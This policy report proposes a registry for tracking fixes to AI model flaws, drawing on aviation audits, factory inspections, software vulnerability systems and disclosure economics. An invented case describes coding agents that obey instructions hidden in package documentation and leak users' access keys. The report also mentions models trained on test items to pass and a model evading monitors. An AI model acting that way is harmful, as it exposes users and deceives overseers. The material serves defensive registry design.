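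Cameroon, whose own plans had gone more than four years without a review, took the complaint to ICAO's assembly. Cameroon's *Monitoring and Evaluation of State Corrective Action Plans* (2022) compares the date of ICAO's last review with the date of the state's own latest update for 20 randomly chosen states. The average gap was 1,256 days, or nearly three and a half years, and the longest was more than seven and a half years. These gaps are not exact waiting times, because a state with a long gap may have updated its plans only recently. Still, ICAO had not reviewed the most recent entry for 19 of the 20 states.

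ICAO's capacity to check has since shrunk. By Jackson's count, it carried out 70 on-site validation missions from 2016 to 2019, before the pandemic stopped travel. From 2022 to 2024 it carried out 15, plus 16 validations from headquarters (ICAO, 2025). In 2025 it carried out 4 missions and 2 validations from headquarters (ICAO, 2026). Full audits held up better, with 15 in 2025.

ICAO's strict rule also applies in only one direction. A validation mission looks at answers that were unsatisfactory, so it can raise a state's score but not lower it. Only a new audit can find that something once satisfactory has lapsed. Among repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, ICAO counted 50 in which the state scored higher than before and 39 in which it scored lower, by about 15 points on average. ICAO sometimes revises its questions, so a lower score does not prove that a particular fix failed. But 44% of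 these repeat audits ended in a lower score, so an old score is weak evidence about the present. In April 2026, for example, South Korea's score for aerodromes, 98.25%, still rested on an audit from May 2008. ICAO had scheduled the next audit for December 2026.

ICAO's *Guidance for States on Developing Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2016) asks a state that misses a target date to enter a revised one, and mentions no penalty. If a state makes no progress, the 2011 edition of ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* lists closer monitoring and help as the options. The manual also says that each state has the final say over its own corrective actions. For the most dangerous deficiencies, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and name the country. Nine such concerns, in six countries, were unresolved at the end of 2024.

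States can also put off the audit. ICAO rescheduled seven of its planned 2025 activities at the state's request, including Cameroon's audit. A newer rule lets ICAO escalate repeated delays, first with a formal demand for information and then, if appropriate, with a significant safety concern. A registry that relies on outside checks needs a similar rule, since a developer could otherwise keep a good record by never being available for a test.

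### Clothing factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding contract. Independent engineers working under the Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers. Each factory then agreed to a corrective action plan with deadlines, and the Accord published the plans on its website, item by item.

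An item was "in progress" until the factory reported the repair. It then became "pending verification", and became "corrected" only after one of the Accord's engineers had inspected the work. Of the four systems, this one separates self-reported from verified status most clearly, and anyone could look up an item's status for a named factory.

The Accord's overall progress rate, which reached about 90% in 2019, was less clear because it combined repairs that engineers had verified with repairs that factories had only reported. It also measured the share of items corrected, and a much smaller share of factories had finished everything on their plans. Slow and expensive work such as fire alarms and structural strengthening tended to come last, so a factory with 95% of its items corrected could still lack a working alarm.

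The sanctions had force because the brands were the factories' customers. A factory that fell behind received warnings, and if it still did not cooperate, it lost the right to supply any of the brands that had signed. The brands had to help make the repairs financially possible, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations. The unions brought two such cases, and both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. In 2020 a new national body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections.

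The inspection method would transfer to AI more easily than the sanctions. Around 200 brands bought from factories that badly needed their orders, but frontier developers are few and have many customers, so a single customer has little leverage. A group of large buyers, such as government departments or banks, could write a similar clause into their contracts that bars new purchases of a product whose serious flaws remain unfixed past their deadline. This would work only if the buyers could switch to another developer and most of them followed it.

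### Software vulnerabilities

Thousands of software products may contain the same faulty component, so tracking a fix first requires a common name for the fault. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has supplied these names since 1999. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, issue the identifiers for products within their scope, and the non-profit MITRE handles disputes. A full entry in the US national database adds a standard name for the affected product, the type of weakness and a severity score. These additions became formal standards only in the mid-2000s, years after the identifiers (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*). An AI registry could likewise start with shared identifiers before there is agreement on how to classify flaws.

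A CVE record describes the vulnerability and has no closing date. For the position of each product, vendors can publish statements in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). VEX allows four statuses:

- **Affected**: the product has the vulnerability, and the vendor recommends some action.
- **Not affected**: the product does not need a fix, for example because it never runs the faulty code. The vendor has to give a reason.
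- **Fixed**: the named versions contain a fix.
- **Under investigation**: the vendor does not know yet.

The vendor normally writes the statement, and nobody is required to check it, so in a corrective-action registry's terms, "fixed" is a self-reported status. The format is useful because each status applies to a specific product and version. A company that uses 500 programs can match the statements against its inventory by computer and see which programs still need attention.

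The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of other programs, shows how CVE handles a failed fix. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a corrected version within days, but other people soon found that the fix was incomplete in some configurations. The failed fix received its own CVE identifier, and another version followed. A customer who had installed the first fix and checked off the first identifier would have thought the flaw was resolved. Like the NTSB, CVE did not reopen the original record, and readers had to find the link to the new one.

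Neither CVE nor VEX sets deadlines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets them for a small subset of vulnerabilities, in its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. Civilian federal agencies must apply the fix for each entry by its due date, or stop using the product if no fix exists. The 2021 directive behind the catalogue set default periods of two weeks for newer vulnerabilities and six months for older ones. Private companies can use the list but don't have to follow it. The deadlines apply to the agencies that use the software, not to the vendor that has to produce the fix, and the public catalogue does not show which agencies met them.

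### Comparing the rules for closing a record

| | Who may close | Proof required | What the public sees | After a missed deadline | If the problem returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Board members | Response showing completed action | Every recommendation and its status | "Unacceptable" status | New recommendation |
| ICAO | Headquarters staff | Evidence for every part of the finding, on site if needed | Some scores, and the most serious concerns | Revised date, possibly closer monitoring | Next full audit may find it |
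| Bangladesh Accord | Accord engineers | Inspection | Each factory's plan, item by item | Warnings, then loss of orders | New finding at a later inspection |
| CVE with VEX | Vendor, for its own product | None beyond the vendor's statement | CVE record, and any statement the vendor publishes | No deadline | New CVE or a revised statement |
| CISA catalogue | Each federal agency, for its own systems | Agency's own report | Vulnerability and due date | No fine | Depends on a new entry or patch |

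Stricter proof requirements lead to longer queues for verification. ICAO has the most demanding rule and thousands of finished plans it has not reviewed, while a software vendor can publish "fixed" the same afternoon. An AI registry can combine fast reporting with strict proof if it shows reported and verified statuses separately. ICAO and the Accord both did this, letting the responsible organisation report progress immediately.

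How much a system publishes is also separate from how much proof of a fix it requires. The NTSB publishes nearly everything but often relies on the recipient's account of the change. ICAO requires much better evidence but shares the plans only with member states and other authorised users. Cameroon removed the names of the 20 states from its paper to protect confidentiality. An AI registry could publish the status and date of each fix without publishing the technical evidence.

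All four systems handle recurring problems poorly. A failed fix usually gets a new record, and the old one still counts as closed in the statistics. This may not matter much for the NTSB, whose staff know the history of each recommendation. It would matter more in a registry that people use to compare companies.

### One flaw and three developers

In this invented case, three developers, A, B and C, each sell an agent that writes software. On 2 March a researcher finds that all three agents may obey instructions hidden in the documentation of a downloaded code package. The agents sometimes send the user's access keys to an outside address when the hidden text tells them to.

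The registry opens one record with a single identifier for the flaw. The shared part of the record holds a description, the finder's name, links to any incidents, and the test. The test is a set of packages with hidden instructions and dummy keys. The tester runs an agent on them 200 times and counts how often it sends a key. The registry decides in advance that a fix passes if there are no failures in 200 runs. Below the shared part, each developer has its own entry. By 10 April the entries look like this:

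| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Developer's own status | Reported complete, 20 March | Not affected, 12 March | None |
| Change or reason given | Agent asks the user before sending any key | Agent has no internet access by default | None |
| Outside test | 0 failures in 200 runs (60 in 200 on version 4.0) | 0 in 200 by default, 50 in 200 with internet access switched on | 44 in 200 |
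| Registry status | Verified closure, version 4.1 only | Not affected by default, affected with internet access | Affected, no response |

Developer A moved from "affected" to "in progress" to "reported complete" within three weeks. The outside test allowed verified closure on 10 April. The tester also ran the old version, which failed 60 times. Without that comparison, a clean result on version 4.1 could have meant either that the fix worked or that the test was broken.

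Developer B gave a true reason for its "not affected" status, as VEX rightly requires, but the reason does not hold for some customers, who have switched on internet access. The entry therefore needs a field for the configuration as well as the version. B's status becomes "affected" for those customers, and B must now plan a fix.

**Developer C** has not answered, and none of the four VEX statuses fits. "Under investigation" would credit C with work it may not be doing. The registry starts with "awaiting response", as the NTSB does, and changes this to "no response" after 30 days. The outside test shows that C's customers are at risk, which C's silence alone could not show. If C replies in May that it is investigating, the registry updates C's own status and adds a due date, but keeps the test result visible.

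On 1 June Developer A releases version 4.2, which it has trained to interrupt users less often. The registry does not carry the April closure over, so the entry for 4.2 begins as "not tested". On 8 June the tester gets 14 failures in 200 runs. This is a recurrence, so the registry reopens the old record, keeps its April result and adds a new due date.

If the record had not named the version, it would still read "verified" in June, and every customer on 4.2 would be relying on a test of a model they no longer used. If it had left out the test, Developer A might have run its own check of 20 attempts and seen no failures. With a true failure rate of 7%, that happens 23% of the time (0.93 to the power of 20), so A could have reported a clean result in good faith. With 200 attempts, the chance is less than one in a million.

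A summary of this record also depends on what it counts. In April, a table of only the developers that had replied would have shown the flaw fixed or absent at both of them. But only one of the three developers in the record had a verified closure at that point, and by June none did.

### What does not carry over to AI

A lock ring is either on the aircraft or missing, but an AI model can fail on one run and not the next. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine-learning models have no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state, and that users expect them to make some mistakes. A single spam message that gets past a filter is not worth reporting, but an easy method for getting past it every time is. They also warn that a vendor might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify. Agreeing on the test and the pass mark before anyone runs the test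 would make such a rejection much harder to justify.

If a fix passes 200 test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1.5%, provided that the runs resemble real use. But if customers' agents open such packages 100,000 times a month, even a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 leaks a month. For a flaw that could do serious damage, 200 runs would be far too few. The registry should therefore publish the number of runs and failures next to the word "verified".

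Updates are a bigger difficulty because retraining a model can affect behaviour that nobody meant to touch, as it did with version 4.2 in the example. By contrast, De Havilland's new instructions stayed in its manual unless someone deliberately removed them, and a software patch usually survives into later versions. The safest rule for models is that a verified closure expires with the next version.

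Under that rule, a registry with 300 closed records for one developer would need 60,000 test runs for each new version. These would be far cheaper than sending experts abroad, as ICAO does, but a strict pass mark would produce false alarms. Suppose all 300 fixes hold well, each with a failure rate of only 0.1%. A test of 200 runs would still show at least one failure 18% of the time, so about 54 records would reopen with every release although nothing had got worse. A second, larger test before reopening a record would catch most of these false alarms.

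Outside testers also need access to a known version of the model, which they rarely have with AI. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers. According to Cattell and colleagues, users often cannot see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the original problem once the developer has changed the model. They add that CVE identifiers are rare for such hosted services. Registry operators could ask developers to label every version and keep the old one available to testers until the record closes. Developers might object to the expense and to keeping a model with a known flaw running, although restricting access to a few testers would limit the risk.

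Another problem is that a developer could train its model on the exact examples in a published test. The model would then pass even though the same trick still worked in different words. Factory owners could not prepare a fire door for inspection in this way. A tester would have to keep some variations of the test private and replace them after use. The registry would record the versions of both the test and the model.

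Finally, a developer can resolve some AI flaws without changing the model. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, and they list redefining that purpose as a possible remedy. For example, a developer whose model gives bad medical answers could declare that the model is not for medical use. This can be sensible, particularly if the developer also blocks medical questions, but people may keep asking them, so "fixed" would be the wrong label. The NTSB gives different kinds of closure different names, and an AI registry could do the same. Marking the record "closed, use no longer supported" would warn customers that the behaviour is still there.

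## Why a company might hide a failure or overstate a fix

Most entries in a shared registry of AI fixes would come from the companies they could harm most. Members of the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would report their own incidents, and software vendors already decide for themselves when to call a flaw fixed. Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of goods, firms with shareholders and polluters. Their models help predict when an AI developer would benefit from reporting honestly. All amounts in the worked examples below are hypothetical.

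### When silence counts as bad news

One well-known argument implies that companies would hide almost nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can stay silent or be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

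Economists call this unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. This continues until only the worst student has no reason to reveal a grade.

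*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. If this applied to AI, customers would treat a missing test result as the worst possible result, and developers would publish their results even if no law required it.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that checking a seller's statement costs nothing. Milgrom points out that the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outside tester can check an individual AI fix, but no test can show that a developer's list of failures is complete. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the seller reports the most favourable ones. A customer who reads ten case studies from a developer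 with 300 known failures is in much the same position.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose developers' scores for how well their fixes hold are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a score costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. Under the condition in Smith's lecture, developers that score below 20 stay silent, and if the cost rises to 50 points, nobody publishes.

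Grossman's second solution, for products whose quality is too expensive to verify, is a warranty against breakdown. The buyer then only needs to observe whether the product fails. A seller who offers less than a full warranty gives buyers reason to suspect the product. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers if a failure it has marked as fixed happens again, which would make a false "fixed" expensive even if nobody inspected the model. However, Grossman assumes that buyers can't influence the chance of a breakdown and will notice one. The way customers configure an AI agent can affect whether it fails, and they may never learn that it leaked their access keys. Such a warranty would work better for obvious failures, such as a deleted database.

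### When outsiders cannot tell what a developer knows

Unravelling fails if a silent company might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) develop in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news. Investors therefore don't assume the worst, and managers can stay silent without revealing that they have bad news.

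A company can also hide a bad test result when tests are sometimes inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test occasionally gives no clear result. Sellers announce good results and stay silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller's result was bad or inconclusive.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the developers with scores from 0 to 100. Let *p* be the share of developers that have not tested their fixes, and ignore the cost of disclosure. Customers value a silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones. A developer that has tested its fixes will publish only if its score is above that average, so the cutoff *T* has to equal the average of the group it creates. In the version of the model that Smith sets out, this gives

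*p*(*T* − 50) + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200 = 0.

If half the developers have not tested their fixes, *T* is about 41. A developer that has tested and scored 5 therefore keeps the result to itself, and customers treat it as if it had scored about 41.

| Developers that have not tested | Tested developers that hide their score | All developers that stay silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a score |
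|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 49% | 95% | 5% |

Even when only 1% of developers have not tested, 9% of the others can hide bad results by staying silent, because outsiders cannot tell them from developers that have not tested. When many developers have not tested, most of the silent ones have nothing to hide, so it is hard to justify suspecting any particular one.

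This model fits AI failures well. Internal monitoring caught only 5% of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, so a developer can plausibly say it did not know about a failure. A developer that has just updated its AI model can also plausibly say it does not know whether old fixes still work, because it may not have retested them.

A developer can't claim ignorance of a failure if there is evidence that it knew, such as a researcher's private report, which shows the date the developer was told. Managers can also reveal that they were hiding something by when they publish it. Jung and Kwon describe how, after investors learn bad news from another source, managers who had stayed silent publish their own information because it is less bad than investors feared. If a developer publishes detailed findings the day after a newspaper story, it probably had them before the story ran.

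### When reporting a failure pays

These models leave out the chance that someone else discovers the failure. Suppose disclosure costs a developer *D* in lost sales, legal fees and bad publicity. If the developer hides the failure, outsiders discover it with probability *q*, and the developer then pays *D* plus a penalty *P* for the concealment. Reporting costs *D* for certain, while hiding costs *q*(*D* + *P*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

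*q* > *D* / (*D* + *P*).

If disclosure costs a company 10 (*D*) and being caught hiding a failure adds a penalty of 30 (*P*), reporting costs less than hiding on average only when the chance of discovery is above 25%. At a 10% chance, hiding costs 4 on average, while reporting costs 10. At 40%, hiding costs 16. Either doubling the penalty to 60 or halving the cost of disclosure to 5 lowers the threshold to 14%. With no penalty, reporting never costs less than hiding, because the worst outcome of hiding is the same as the certain outcome of reporting.

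Some failures are more likely to be discovered than others. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may notice, but if a model evades its monitors during an internal test, probably nobody outside the developer will ever know. A developer that followed the rule would report the first failure and hide the second, so the registry would be most complete for failures that were likely to come out anyway.

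Hiding a failure is more attractive when discovery would come later. Suppose outsiders would discover the failure only after three years and the company discounts future losses by 20% a year. The loss of 40 is then worth about 23 today, and the threshold rises from 25% to 43%. Executives who expect to leave within three years may discount the loss even more.

Confidentiality, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If a confidential report costs only 2 and public discovery of a hidden failure still costs 40, the threshold falls to 5%. This is the economic case for closed exchanges such as the Frontier Model Forum's. It also fits Wei and Heim's suggestion to separate reporting for learning from reporting for accountability.

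**Tracking fixes can reduce reporting.** Suppose a proper fix costs 20, and the developer would skip it if nobody followed up. In a registry that does follow up, reporting costs 30 (10 for disclosure and 20 for the fix). Discovery of a hidden failure costs 60 instead of 40, because the developer then has to make the fix as well. Reporting is now the less costly choice only if the chance of discovery is above 50%, up from 25% without follow-up. This applies only to failures the developer would not have fixed on its own, but follow-up is most useful for those failures.

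Larger damages don't always increase disclosure either. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who has a legal duty to disclose and must compensate buyers if an investigation shows that the seller withheld information. Over a wide range, higher damages reduce disclosure, because buyers who know they may be compensated will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more profitable. Suppose half the developers in the earlier example have tested their fixes, investigators expose half of all withheld scores, and damages equal the amount customers overpaid. The cutoff then rises from 41 to about 45, so more developers hide their scores.

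The result depends on who receives the money and how the law sets the amount. It assumes that damages are proportional to the overpayment and that expected damages don't exceed the company's gain from hiding. A fixed fine paid to the government would not make customers pay more when a company stays silent, so it should increase disclosure, as in the simple rule.

### When a false claim of a fix pays

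A developer that has reported a failure can fix it or falsely claim to have fixed it. The false claim is cheaper on average when the fix costs more than the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. If the fix costs 20 and exposure costs 100, for example, the false claim is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

A check exposes a false claim only if the test is sensitive enough to detect the failure. The earlier coding agent leaked keys in 7% of runs, so a test of 20 runs would detect a leak about 77% of the time. If the registry checks a quarter of reported fixes this way, the chance of exposure is about 19%, and the developer still does slightly better by making the false claim than by making the fix. With 200 runs per test, a check would almost certainly expose the false claim, so the chance rises to 25% and the developer does better to make the fix.

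The developer might also block only the exact prompt that testers replay, which would cost 5 instead of 20. Checking all fixes rather than a quarter of them would then make no difference, because the patch would always pass.

A recurring failure can reveal a missing fix without any formal check, but it is poor evidence that the developer lied. Fixes reported in good faith can also fail, and retraining can undo them by accident. Outsiders again can't tell what the developer knew, and the loss from exposure may be much smaller than 100 if the developer can blame an update. A registry that required developers to submit the test results behind each "complete" entry would make that excuse easier to check.

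The developer can also admit that the failure is still open. Suppose it would lose 15 by admitting this, because customers and journalists treat open records as a scandal. If the chance of exposure is 10%, it would lose only 10 on average by making a false claim, so it makes one. If it would lose only 5 by admitting the failure, it tells the truth. The flaw remains in both cases, but in the second, customers know about it and can protect themselves. This is a good reason not to rank developers by how few open records they have.

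### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator can encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for those who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that people who have broken a rule will report it if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

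Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, of which 200 have broken a rule. It inspects 10% of them, at $50,000 per inspection, and fines violators $1 million. Violators pay an average of $100,000 each, and the inspections cost $5 million. The regulator then offers a fine of $100,000, or slightly less, to firms that report themselves, and all 200 violators accept. It inspects 10% of the other 800 firms for $4 million, saving $1 million. Firms have as much reason to obey the rule as before, since breaking it still costs them about $100,000. Kaplow and Shavell add that violators who dislike risk benefit from paying a known amount instead of risking a large fine.

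The regulator can't stop inspecting, because if the chance of getting caught fell to zero, the reduced fine would have to be zero too. A registry also needs money to check what firms do after they report, which the model leaves out. Checking the fixes at 10% of the 200 self-reporting firms, at the same cost per visit, would use up the entire $1 million.

The more serious difficulty for AI is that regulators control only part of the cost of reporting. The developer in the earlier example loses 10 from disclosure and faces a penalty of 30 for concealment. If the chance of discovery is 5%, hiding the failure costs 2 on average, which is 5% of the penalty and the disclosure loss combined. Even if a regulator promised not to fine the developer for the failure, reporting would still cost more than hiding it if the 10 consisted of lost customers. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed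 190 to make reporting the less expensive choice. A safe harbour could reduce any part of the 10 that comes from lawsuits, but not the part that comes from lost customers.

Kaplow and Shavell's model also assumes that violators know what they have done. For AI developers, this is often not true.

### Why penalties can discourage companies from looking

In a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the American brewer Coors discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) say in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that the regulator would never have known about the violations without the company's own investigation.

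Pfaff and Sanchirico model a firm that must pay to investigate a problem before it can fix it. They assume that an investigation produces documents that make the regulator more likely to learn of the problem too. The following numbers show why the firm then investigates too little.

Suppose a problem causes harm of 100 and costs 40 to fix. The regulator has a 50% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 20% chance if it has not. With a fine of 200, a firm that has investigated faces an expected fine of 100, equal to the harm, so it prefers to pay 40 for the fix. But a firm that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only 40. If it investigated, it would spend 40 on the fix plus the cost of the investigation, so it doesn't investigate. Society loses the net gain of 60 from the fix, less the cost of the investigation.

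Some problems are too expensive to fix. If the fix cost 150, investigating would raise the firm's expected fine from 40 to 100 and bring it no benefit.

In principle, a higher fine for firms that have not investigated would solve this. A fine of 500 would make the expected cost of ignorance 100 (20% of 500), and the firm would investigate whenever an investigation cost less than 60, which is also best for society. But regulators usually can't see how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing fines on what regulators can see: how they found the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what corrective action it took.

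In its 1995 audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency used some of the same evidence, though not in the way Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend. It waived the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if a firm found the problem through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60, took steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperated. A firm that met every condition except the systematic audit got a 75% reduction. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify. Industry thought this was not enough, and by 2000, 21 states had passed laws that let firms keep some audit findings out of evidence.

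Secrecy of that kind would protect companies that investigate, but it would also keep their findings out of a public registry. Corrective actions are more promising evidence that a company looks for flaws, because it usually has to find a flaw before fixing it. A developer with 80 well-documented fixes has clearly been looking, while one with three may not have been.

A strict duty to publish every test result can have a similar effect on incentives. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 100, a developer that can hide a bad score gains from testing, because it may get a good score to advertise. If it must publish every result, it can expect an average score of 50 from testing. If customers also value untested developers at 50, because they know that a developer with no published score hasn't tested, then testing gives it no advantage with them on average. The law would therefore have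 to require testing as well as publication.

### Sharing with competitors

Telling a rival about a flaw helps the rival but takes some time and causes the developer some embarrassment. Suppose each of two developers has a lesson to share, and a developer that shares its lesson loses 3 points while the other gains 8. If both share, each gains 5. But a developer that stays silent while the other shares gains 8. Staying silent saves each developer 3 points whatever the other does, so both stay silent and gain nothing.

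Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, find this kind of free-riding among firms that share security information. In their model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at a lower cost. But firms that share also spend less on their own security, so the overall level can rise or fall depending on the value of the shared information. Without an outside incentive, each firm breaks the agreement to share and tries to benefit from what the others spend.

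One possible incentive is to share safety information only with developers that contribute it, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. In the example with two developers, a developer would then gain 5 by sharing and 0 by staying out. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details about training and deployment only to governments, which reduces the commercial risk of taking part. However, a developer could still qualify by reporting a dozen minor jailbreaks while leaving out its worst failure. A rule that members must update the fix status of every flaw another member reports to them would be harder to satisfy with minor reports.

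Competition does not necessarily make sharing less worthwhile. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) finds that sharing is more valuable when products are closer substitutes, and that firms that share more also invest more in security. This is encouraging for AI, where customers can often replace one model with another. However, the result holds under particular assumptions about prices and demand, and Smith warns that models of disclosure between rivals give very different answers when those assumptions change.

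According to Smith, what a firm discloses perhaps depends most on whether its good news is good or bad for its rivals. Firms readily announce progress that would discourage competitors and tend to withhold information that would help them. An AI developer's announcement that it had fixed a flaw would discourage competitors, while an explanation of the fix might help them. Developers would probably cooperate more with a registry that collected only the status of each fix than with one that collected methods, but they would learn less from it.

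When several developers know about the same flaw, one developer's decision whether to disclose it also affects the others. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that, under some conditions, informed parties reveal more when others do so if hiding information hurts them more than disclosing it. If disclosing it hurts them more, they reveal less because they leave the job to someone else. Adding another informed party can then leave the audience worse off. Six developers that know about a flaw may therefore produce no more warnings than one, unless staying silent hurts them.

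### Reputation, customers and shared damage

Companies disclose more bad news than the basic models predict, according to research on earnings forecasts cited by Smith. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits over disclosing bad news late. If a reputation for candour is worth 6 to an AI developer each time it reports a failure, the net loss from reporting falls from 10 to 4, and the chance of discovery above which reporting is the better choice falls from 25% to 10%.

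A reputation for candour is valuable only if outsiders can eventually tell candid developers from silent ones. If hidden failures never come out, a silent developer looks just as honest as a candid one, and more reliable. Reputation can therefore strengthen outside discovery but not replace it. Independent researchers who occasionally expose a hidden failure make candour more valuable even for developers they never test.

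Large customers can demand more disclosure than the market provides. A bank, for example, could require a developer to sign a statement saying it knows of no unfixed flaw of a certain kind. Staying silent about a flaw may be legal, but signing a false statement is a breach of contract, so the developer would risk a larger penalty by hiding one. The bank would also need to ask which tests the developer ran and when, so that the developer doesn't benefit from not looking for flaws.

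Other customers won't ask, because they don't know what can go wrong. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist with some customers who don't know that a product might have an adverse effect. The firm is less likely to disclose the effect when more customers are unaware that it's possible.

Developers have a better reason to help one another when they would share the damage from an accident. If one company's agent causes a disaster, all of them may face new restrictions and frightened customers. Suppose a developer would lose 20 units from a rival's accident, and sending a warning uses 3 units but cuts the chance of that accident by 25 percentage points. The warning saves the developer 5 units on average, so it should send the warning even if it gets nothing in return. But if the rival's customers would switch to the developer after the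 accident, the developer gains from staying silent. Disasters are likely to hurt the whole industry, while ordinary failures mostly hurt the company responsible, so developers have the strongest motive to warn each other about disasters, which are the rarest events.

News of a serious failure at one developer can frighten customers and lawmakers even if the failure harmed nobody, and that would hurt the other developers too. Developers may therefore have good reason to warn one another privately about a flaw and agree not to tell anyone else.

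## Experiments on audits, notifications and publicity

Economic models suggest that companies report more honestly when someone else might check, but they don't show how large the effect is. Researchers can measure it by changing one condition for a random half of a group and comparing the two halves. The most useful studies of this kind deal with factory pollution and insecure websites. None of the studies below tested a corrective-action registry or involved an AI developer.

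### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Safeguards include a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm, and auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

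Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
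- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old rules. Neither these factories nor their auditors knew about the visits in advance. Comparing the two sets of readings shows how far the auditors departed from the truth:

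| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to independent readings | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires its own auditor | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of soot and dust readings above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the independent readings. A registry could look for the same pattern without retesting anything. If a fix may fail at most 5 times in 200 runs and one tester keeps reporting 4 failures, someone should repeat that tester's work.

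The new rules changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new rules.

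About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement was in waste water and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

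The regulator's penalties probably explain why the other factories did so little. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. A registry that accurately reports failed fixes may likewise change little if no customer or regulator acts on them.

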